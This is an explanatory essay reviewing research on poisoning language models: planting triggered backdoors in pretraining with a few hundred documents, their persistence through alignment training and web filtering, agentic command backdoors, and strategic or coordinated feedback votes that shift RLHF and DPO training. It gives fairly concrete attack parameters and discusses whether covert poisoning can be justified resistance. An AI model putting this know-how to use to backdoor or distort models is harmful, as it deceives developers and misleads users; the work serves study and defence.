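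Secret resistance can also be right. People who helped slaves escape through the Underground Railroad broke the law covertly, and few would now condemn them. They were justified by how serious the wrong was, not by appealing openly to fellow citizens. Data poisoning is more like this kind of resistance, or the salt in the sugar bowls, than like the bus boycott. Its defenders therefore need to show that their grievance is serious enough to outweigh the deception and the harm to others, and a general reference to civil disobedience doesn't show that.

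### Strategic votes instead of false labels

Voting theory offers a defence of mass distortion that doesn't depend on the size of the grievance. Questions such as how high the minimum wage should be, or which side of that debate a chatbot should present first, have no true label for the Dawid–Skene model to recover. A developer can only combine people's preferences, and people who understand how the developer does this have a reason to misstate their own.

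*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which an evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3. If everyone rates honestly, the average is 5. She can pull the average down to 4, closer to her preferred 3, by giving a score below 3. The median would stay at 6 whatever score she gave. Honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 would produce these numbers if she changed her 3 to a 0.

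Raters can gain by exaggerating when scores are averaged, because every extra point moves the average. With a median, a rater who wants a lower result already has a score below the middle value, and lowering it further doesn't change the result. She could move the median only by giving a score above it, which would push the result away from her ideal. This assumes that each person has one ideal value and likes results less the further they are from it.

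A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance lets one fixed person decide. This result doesn't apply to the median, which assumes limits on what people may prefer. A majority vote between two options is also strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less.

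Users can exaggerate their preferences even when they only choose between two answers, because a developer pools the choices into a reward model that puts many answers on one scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who prefers one answer by 0.4 points chooses it only about 60% of the time. If she chooses it every time, her mild preference has the same effect on training as a very strong one.

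She can also misreport a comparison she doesn't care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that RLHF can implicitly rank answers by the Borda count, which gives raters a reason to lie. In a Borda count, an answer scores one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. Suppose five people rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and three people rank them B, A, C. Honest votes give A 13 points, B 11 and C 0. If the three supporters of B pretend to prefer C to A, A falls to 10 and B wins with 11, even though a majority prefers A. If only one of them had lied, A would still have won with 12.

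All three still vote honestly between A and B, so a developer who checked only those votes would find nothing wrong. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) proposes that public chatbot rankings, which often use the Bradley–Terry formula, have the same weakness. It also proposes that participants can vote honestly and still favour a model through the prompts they choose to submit.

### What strategyproof feedback learning costs

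*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the trained model to suit their own tastes. Each rater judges a fixed set of comparisons and may answer as if they had different preferences. The developer wants to maximize the average benefit to all raters. The paper shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case destroy almost all of the benefit by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

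Preventing distortion completely can greatly reduce how much raters benefit from the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With 100 raters that is 1%, and more data doesn't raise the limit. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater, who may disagree with all the others, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless. Real preferences may be far from this worst case.

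They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's reward weights separately, with a margin of error around each estimate. For every feature of an answer, it takes the median weight across raters. Because of the margins there are many possible medians, and the method trains the model to do well under the least favourable one. With d features, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is of order

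κ√(d/n),

where κ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover all the features well. If raters are honest, or follow a strategy that is never worse than the alternatives, the loss of average benefit is at most of order

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The first term shrinks with more raters, but the second grows with them unless each one supplies far more data. With 10 features, 100 raters and κ* = 1, and ignoring constants, the second term falls to 0.1 only when each rater has judged ten million pairs. This is an upper bound, so the method might do well with much less, but the proof doesn't promise it.

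The impossibility result and the algorithm both assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the raters represent the population. The algorithm also needs a model that can adjust every feature independently, for example by becoming more cautious without becoming less detailed. It uses comparisons assigned in advance, whereas live users choose their own prompts. It must also keep each person's ratings together.

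Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead count only which side each person takes on each question, not how strongly they feel, so people can't gain influence by exaggerating their feelings. They show that ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those that users later ask. This is compatible with the finding that existing methods reward misreporting, because the two analyses make different assumptions. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis, raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, so a perfectly consistent rater appears to feel strongly. Their trained model also maximizes reward, whereas the one in the newer analysis answers in proportion to the votes.

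Ignoring how strongly people feel has its own drawback, because a majority that hardly cares can override a minority with a great deal at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one simple rule that ignores strength of feeling, and in effect answers as a randomly chosen participant would, can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total benefit. On four datasets of real choices, including kidney allocation and chatbot answers, the rule lost only a limited fraction of that benefit.

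*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes another remedy, a scheme that rewards accurate reporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and people who distort ratings for a political cause may not respond to them.

### Why coalitions are harder to deter

These guarantees cover one person who misreports while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A group can sometimes gain by misreporting together even when no member could gain alone. Suppose three people vote on three changes to a chatbot's answers, and each change needs two votes. Each person gains 3 from the change they want and loses 1 from either of the others. If all vote honestly, every change fails. Nobody can gain by lying alone, because a vote for someone else's change would pass it and leave the voter 1 worse off. But if two of them vote for each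 other's changes as well as their own, both changes pass. Each of the two gains 2, and the third person loses 2. Question-by-question majority voting does not prevent this trade, even though it is strategyproof for individuals.

A strategyproof rule also takes the list of voters as given. A collective can move the result without gaming the rule by recruiting people who would otherwise not have rated anything. Even a median shifts if the recruits' ratings are all at one extreme. Some members may not care about the model's answers and only want the company to fail. In voting theory, their wish for a bad model would count as one more preference.

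### Self-selection and candour

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters represent the population, but activists don't, because the people who choose to take part are those with strong views and spare time. Vincent and colleagues note that the people best placed to poison data are machine-learning researchers and others with technical skills, who are already fairly privileged. A right to distort data for a cause would also extend to hate groups, which they say have exploited gaps in search results in much the same way.

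Defenders can reply that the existing pool isn't representative either. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, who enters the pool of raters already determines how much each person counts. Some ratings also don't express real opinions. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgement of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's routine cleaning can evidently matter as much as a campaign. These points undermine the idea that a collective spoils a faithful record of public opinion, but they don't make the collective more representative. A developer can recruit the missing groups if it knows that a panel is skewed, but it can't correct for a campaign of unknown size.

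Critics also object that a false rating is not a stated preference. Everyone understands that a ballot is for choosing a winner, and each voter gets one, whereas a thumbs-down button is for reporting what the user thinks of an answer. Defenders can answer that companies turn these reports into rewards, so a thumbs-down works as a vote whatever the button was meant for. That reply is fair for tone or political slant, but it fails for invented facts. The number of people who died in a border clash is a matter of fact, and a thousand people who publish a false number aren't expressing a preference about it. The voting argument therefore justifies much less distortion of public text than of ratings.

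### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its data-poisoning duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring or education, so it doesn't cover every chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change how the systems work or what they produce. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for areas such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

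The law is less clear for people who poison data. The Monash researchers think that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply and that interfering with a model would probably breach a company's terms of service. Vincent and colleagues consider the legality of poisoning an open question.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify whether a customer who gives dishonest feedback through the button provided is an "unauthorised third party". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the article's fifth paragraph, which contains the duty to address data poisoning, as covering deliberate manipulation. They interpret the fourth as covering unintended errors, including those that arise from interaction with people. The fourth paragraph sets a stricter standard, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible".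 On this reading, a provider's duty depends partly on whether users meant to distort the data, which the provider can't determine from their votes alone.

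## Does the share or the number of poisoned documents matter in pretraining?

Both matter, depending on the attacker's aim. A few hundred documents can train a model to react to a phrase that honest writers never use, largely regardless of the size of the rest of the corpus. General damage to a model depends on the share of bad text in the whole corpus. The evidence suggests that a collective's ability to shift a model's answers on a subject many people write about depends on the share of text on that subject that is bad, although the experiments so far are small and mostly concern plain facts.

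### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which would be ten billion tokens in a corpus of ten trillion. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

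The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard the tokens of a text are to predict, and gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

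The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller, yet the attack was not clearly less effective on the largest model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

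In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack was similarly successful when the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. The model needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of times, and a batch produces only one adjustment however many poisoned examples it contains.

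Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for this. The same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A constant number of poisoned documents can be enough without contradicting the contamination bounds or the rarity theorem. The bounds limit only the average error, and under the theorem any positive share is enough if honest text never contains the phrase. In practice, a model needs a certain number of examples to learn the link, and extra text on other subjects doesn't raise that number much.

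A corpus of ten trillion tokens is nearly 40 times larger than the largest in the experiment. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant at that scale, the poison would make up about four of every 100 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours. They left open whether more complex ones need more documents, and whether a backdoor from so few documents would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

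### What survives alignment training

An earlier experiment had looked at survival, with far more poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then gave the models clean post-training, first on good example answers and then with DPO. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted:

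| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Persisted |

One plausible reason for the exception is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts the planted behaviour, but includes nothing about the trigger for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, since the trigger often made them incoherent.

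The gibberish backdoor persisted even when the team cut the poison to 0.001% of the text, or one million tokens. That is about two and a half times as many as Souly and colleagues later needed to backdoor a model before any alignment training. But every model in the 2024 experiment was trained on the same amount of text, so the share and the number always changed together, and the team couldn't tell from the results which one mattered.

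A backdoor for a more complex behaviour needs much more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that a trigger would make the agent run an attacker's command, then trained the agent on clean data in three further stages. They counted a test as a success for the attacker if the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts.

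| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training barely weakened the stronger version. In the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Without the trigger, the agents almost never gave the command, and they scored within a point of clean models on general benchmarks.

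Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare-string trigger. In single runs of the largest model, the attack's success rate fell from 20% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The smallest share still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, so 250 documents is not a universal threshold. Because the corpus always had 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether the stronger attack worked because of its larger number of poisoned documents or its larger share.

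Further pretraining on clean text also weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued training their English-to-German models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success declined at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had too few cases to say why, so a developer couldn't predict from these results when a backdoor would disappear.

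### What filtering removes before training

All of these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. On the real web, a crawler has to collect it first, and it then has to get past several filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poison is lost at these steps when it is placed in comments under web pages. The paper assumes one attacker with automated accounts, but a real person's comment would go through the same steps.

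The team found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. It replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted texts of about 37 words, so that nothing false went onto the live web. It then processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of planted comments left |
|---|---|---|
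| Extracting plain text from the page | 71.9% | 72% |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 21% |
| Keeping only English text | 40.4% | 8% |
| Scoring the quality of the page | 47.1% | 4% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference, which is unsurprising for comments on many different pages, since the pages themselves aren't duplicates. The other filters removed most of the planted comments, but they removed ordinary comments about as often. Ordinary comments passed the filtering stages 7.2% of the time and planted ones 5.5%, a difference the team didn't consider significant. The filters assess whole pages, so they mostly remove a comment because of the page around it, not because they detect the poison.

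About 0.13% of attempts to comment on random pages would reach the corpus, counting pages that have no comments. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. A collective whose members wrote only where comments are open would need roughly 6,300 comments to place as many, because about 96% would be lost. Both figures assume that a page with a 37-word comment affects a model as much as one of the 1,680-token documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, which is doubtful.

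Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. Rewriting therefore protects well against the kind of attack used in the best-known backdoor experiment, but much less against a political campaign, whose claims read like any other opinion.

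Giving trusted sources more weight reduces the influence of comment sections, but it increases the influence of any false text in the trusted sources. Zhang and colleagues note that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the open model OLMo and that, by an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be roughly 0.27% of the corpus, well above the shares that left lasting backdoors. Graf and colleagues propose extracting comments separately and giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on without an account. They didn't measure how much either step would help, and requiring registration would not stop a collective whose members have genuine accounts.

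### When clean data make the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can, in some cases, strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than weaken it. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It still answered in English when prompts mentioned other names.

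Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training time wasn't the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones also did little, producing German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was zero when all were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned.

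This experiment relies on language models' odd ability to pick up traits from the output of another copy of themselves, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. But the team saw the same pattern in experiments that don't rely on this ability. When 600 training examples paired the name Michael with archaic bird names, one model wrote in a 19th-century style in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. After the team added 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names, the rate was 71.9%. In a simple image classifier, adding clean examples raised the success rate of a planted mislabelling from 9.8% to 60.5%.

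Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. If a patient always takes two drugs together and gets a rash, nobody can tell which drug caused it. If other patients take only the first drug and stay well, the second is probably responsible. Similarly, the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the trait, so adding them leads the model to link the trait to the trigger instead.

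This works well only when the clean data resemble the poison, and unrelated examples weakened the effect. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In a second model, 600 poisoned bird names produced a rate of 77.3%, but 100 in a training set of the same size produced only 7.7%. Because the experiments concern fine-tuning, they don't show that honest web text strengthens poison in pretraining. But they show that a developer can test a suspicious batch of data by itself, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after mixing it with good data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

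### General damage depends on the share

The backdoor experiments suggest that a large number of poisoned documents isn't enough to make a model worse at everything. In the agent experiment, a share of 0.1% meant about half a million poisoned documents, and general ability barely changed.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the damage directly. They trained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text, and compared each with a clean model of the same design and training length. The measure was Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law,

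Δ ≈ C × cᵃ,

in which C and a depend on the size of the model and the stage of training.

The exponent a determines how much a small collective can achieve. In a simple theory, a should be 2. Bad data move the model's parameters by a distance proportional to c, and the loss rises with the square of that distance because the clean model sits at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. A tenth of the poison would therefore do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which the simple theory can't explain.

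Halder and colleagues show that such exponents can arise when the data contain rare but informative extremes. Limiting the influence of extreme values also limits the poison, but it loses some of the honest signal. In their solvable model, q describes how quickly extreme values become rare. If the number of parameters grows in step with the data, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If data are plentiful relative to parameters, it is 2 − 2/q. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to about a quarter in the first case and about a twentieth in the second.

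Small shares of poisoned text can therefore do more harm than the simple theory predicts, but the harm still shrinks as the share of clean text grows. The experiments used random corruption, and a collective might choose more harmful text. But even the million writers in the earlier example would supply at most 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

### From a planted fact to a view of a subject

A political collective would usually want to shift the model's answers for everyone, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. Several experiments have planted claims that need no trigger, and some worked with very little text.

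In the best-known study, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers at the New York hospital system NYU Langone simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training corpus, by adding false medical articles written by a model. Misinformation in as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output, and standard medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. The team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a check needs settled facts, which a dispute over taxation lacks.

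The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, but the false articles covered only a few subjects. If honest text on one treatment made up 0.01% of a corpus, adding false text on it equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make about 9% of the text on that treatment false. The result is therefore as consistent with an effect that depends on the share of false text on a subject as with one that depends on the number of false articles.

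Graf and colleagues offer better evidence on this point, because they varied the size of the corpus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how much more often the model favoured the planted brand than a clean model did. Pairs of runs with similar amounts of poison, but a tenfold difference in its share, can be read from their results:

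| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | +9.5 points (0.01%) | +11.1 points (0.001%) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | +16.0 points (0.01%) | +11.2 points (0.001%) |
| Just under 3 million | +18.6 points (0.1%) | +17.6 points (0.01%) |
| 5 to 6 million | +20.1 points (0.1%) | +18.7 points (0.01%) |

The effects in each row are fairly similar, so the number of poisoned tokens predicts them better than the share does. Larger models may also learn more from the same share, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a preference between two brands is a narrow target. Many people write about Boeing and Airbus, but few directly say which is better for cargo.

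Clean fine-tuning removed most of this effect in the larger models. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, 2.6 of the original 19 points remained in the model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 7.4 of 18.6 in the smallest model. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so developers can't count on fine-tuning to remove them.

Poisoning can also change a model's answer to a direct question with much less effect on its related answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on statements naming false capitals, with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used a fixed rule to pick a capital from the answers.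 This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. A collective that measured its success by asking the chatbot one direct question would greatly overestimate its effect on the model.

The reverse can also happen, as Tian and Rizoiu found with a real political story. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. After further training that included 100 passages based on the posts, models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 general accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a fact-checker who looked only for that number would miss more than half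 of the false accounts. In a follow-up that varied the number and the wording separately, models learned the false story from passages that spoke of arson arrests, even when those passages gave the correct figure of 24.

Later training didn't fully undo these changes. In one test with the capitals, further training on other countries raised the number of prompts with false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. But models in which false statements had originally replaced the true ones then succeeded at the guessing task only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same correction without the earlier poison. When the false statements had been added alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Adding false statements without removing true ones is closer to what a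 collective could do on the open web, where it can't delete what honest people wrote.

Warnings in the text may not help much either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that began by stating that they were false. The warning weakened the models' acceptance of outrageous claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked directly, the same models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy. A developer could therefore use a model to filter out such documents before training, but only if the writers had labelled them.

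The clearest evidence on well-documented subjects comes from *Layer of Truth* by Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025). They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 established facts, such as the capital of France. A chosen share of the text stated a plausible falsehood instead of the fact.

| False share of the text on these facts | Answers that gave the falsehood |
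|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% |

About a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, the models gave the false version about a tenth of the time when its share was 10%, and a little under half the time when it was 50%. These rates are close to those of an idealised model that reproduces each version in proportion to its share of the training text. The number of false documents alone doesn't explain the results. When all the text was false, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. At a share of 10%, the full run of 12,000 steps contained slightly more false text than those 1,000 steps, but true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one and most answers stayed correct.

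For a subject with a billion tokens of honest text, a collective would have to write about 110 million tokens to reach a 10% share, and a billion to match the honest writers. If each person wrote 10,000 tokens, it would need about 11,000 people to reach 10% and 100,000 to match the honest writers, and more if filtering removed some of their text. Churina and colleagues chose facts on which honest writers agree. On subjects where honest writers are already divided, such as the minimum wage, a smaller collective could put one side in the majority.

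## How far can user feedback move a deployed model?

People who rate answers have less control over what a model learns than people who publish text, but developers train on far fewer ratings than web pages, so each rating can count for more. In experiments, a few hundred coordinated votes changed which of two statements a small model chose, but seldom made it state a new falsehood in its own words. Uncoordinated votes probably helped make ChatGPT flatter its users.

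### From a vote to an answer

When a developer trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, unexpected votes have the most effect. If the model gives answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B, a vote for A adjusts the scores with a weight of 0.1 and a vote for B with a weight of 0.9. Training converges when the predicted chance equals A's actual share of the votes.

The next step can magnify a small lead. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. With two possible answers, the best compromise is

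odds after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

DPO aims for the same result. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a β of 0.1 in most of its experiments. At that value, if a model starts out giving two answers equally often and one of them gets 55% of the votes, the model ends up giving that answer 88% of the time.

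| Collective's share of votes on the question | Answers on its side if honest votes split 50–50 | Answers on its side if honest votes split 60–40 against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 55% | 2% |
| 5% | 73% | 6% |
| 10% | 88% | 17% |
| 20% | 98% | 69% |

At β = 1, the answers would match the votes. The table assumes one question, two fixed answers and training that continues until nothing changes. Real models train briefly on many questions, so the effect would usually be smaller. Pathmanathan and colleagues found, as the formula suggests, that poisoning worked better with a lower β and more passes through the data.

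### Users who can only prompt and vote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a collective of ordinary users. Its attacker can write prompts and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't edit the model's answers. To get a false statement into the training data, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewards the false one. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, so eliciting it also works on a much stronger model. The team didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, however.

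The team simulated the votes rather than collecting them from real users. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. The training method, KTO, learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of comparisons between pairs of responses.

| What the votes promoted | Poisoned option chosen in a two-choice test | Open-ended answers |
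|---|---|---|
| The existence of an invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Model returned to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model returned to its earlier answers |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% contained the flaw |

The result for the invented animal is a large change from 5%. The 53% for insecure code is close to the 50% that guessing would give on a two-choice test, so the open-ended result is better evidence on that topic. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the change.

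The false facts didn't carry over to open-ended answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, the false facts appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a claim that contradicts what it has learned. If so, because a model can already argue either side of the minimum wage debate, votes could shift its slant on that issue more easily than they could teach it a false fact. The team didn't test a political question.

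In the financial-news test, the false headline still won 73% of the time when the team mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The paper concludes that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes. But the ordinary examples came from a general dataset and had little to do with the stock market, so they didn't contradict the poisoned votes. On a subject that honest users also rate, many of their votes would.

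A collective could easily supply two hundred votes. However, the prompts are unusual enough that a developer could search for them, since each one contains the false statement and asks for a random choice. The effect also depends on the training method. The paper reports much smaller effects with DPO than with KTO, at 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers, although it describes the results as comparable.

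The team also tried putting false answers to plain questions directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach false facts quite well, and ordinary users are less able to exploit this mostly because they can't write the answers themselves.

### Choosing which votes to distort

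Other experiments give the attacker powers that ordinary raters lack. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker could change only labels, but could search the entire dataset and use a clean reward model to choose which ones to change. The aim was to make a chatbot's answers longer, which raises costs for customers who pay by the token. The attacker flipped the 5% of labels that would favour length most while affecting safety least. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one percentage point.

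For comparison, the team flipped labels at random among the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. This roughly simulates some raters always choosing the longer answer, a rule that members of a collective could follow without seeing the dataset. Answers grew to 74 tokens, nearly half the effect of the optimized attack. The share of harmful answers also rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, which would make the campaign easier to notice. If honest raters preferred the shorter answer half the time, members following this rule would change only half of their votes, so the collective would need to cast about 10% of all ratings to flip 5% of the labels.

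Choosing which comparisons to flip helped attackers even more with DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a clean model and flipped the comparisons on which it was most certain, because these carry the most weight in training. They also added a trigger to the prompts. After 212 flips in a dataset of 42,537 comparisons (0.5%), the model's answers to triggered prompts had an average harmfulness rating of 3.4 out of 5. Matching that with random flips required flipping about 4% of the comparisons. At 0.5%, random flips produced a rating of 2.3, no higher than at 0.1%.

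Without a trigger, the attack was much weaker, and flipping a selected 25% of labels did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%. A collective also couldn't rely on an open model to find the best targets for a private one, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) selected comparisons using a reward model's internal features related to safety. Flipping a small number of labels substantially lowered the reward model's safety score but barely changed its chat score. Removing the comparisons that ranked lowest on these features improved the safety score, so the same method can also help the developer. Ordinary users can't see these features, so in practice the developer would have the advantage.

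### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned chatbot

Poisoned feedback can distort a reward model without distorting the chatbot trained with it. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an attack in which annotators put a secret word in harmful prompts and voted for the more harmful answer. With 0.5% of comparisons poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the attackers had to poison about 5% of comparisons for the word to make the final chatbot give harmful answers.

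During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers, so the attackers no longer decide which ones are rewarded. A smaller share was enough when training lasted longer or the attack covered a single topic. A single-topic attack would suit a political collective.

DPO skips this stage, and Pathmanathan and colleagues cite their 0.5% result as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable. But flipping randomly chosen comparisons achieved little at that share, so much of the difference comes from knowing which comparisons to change.

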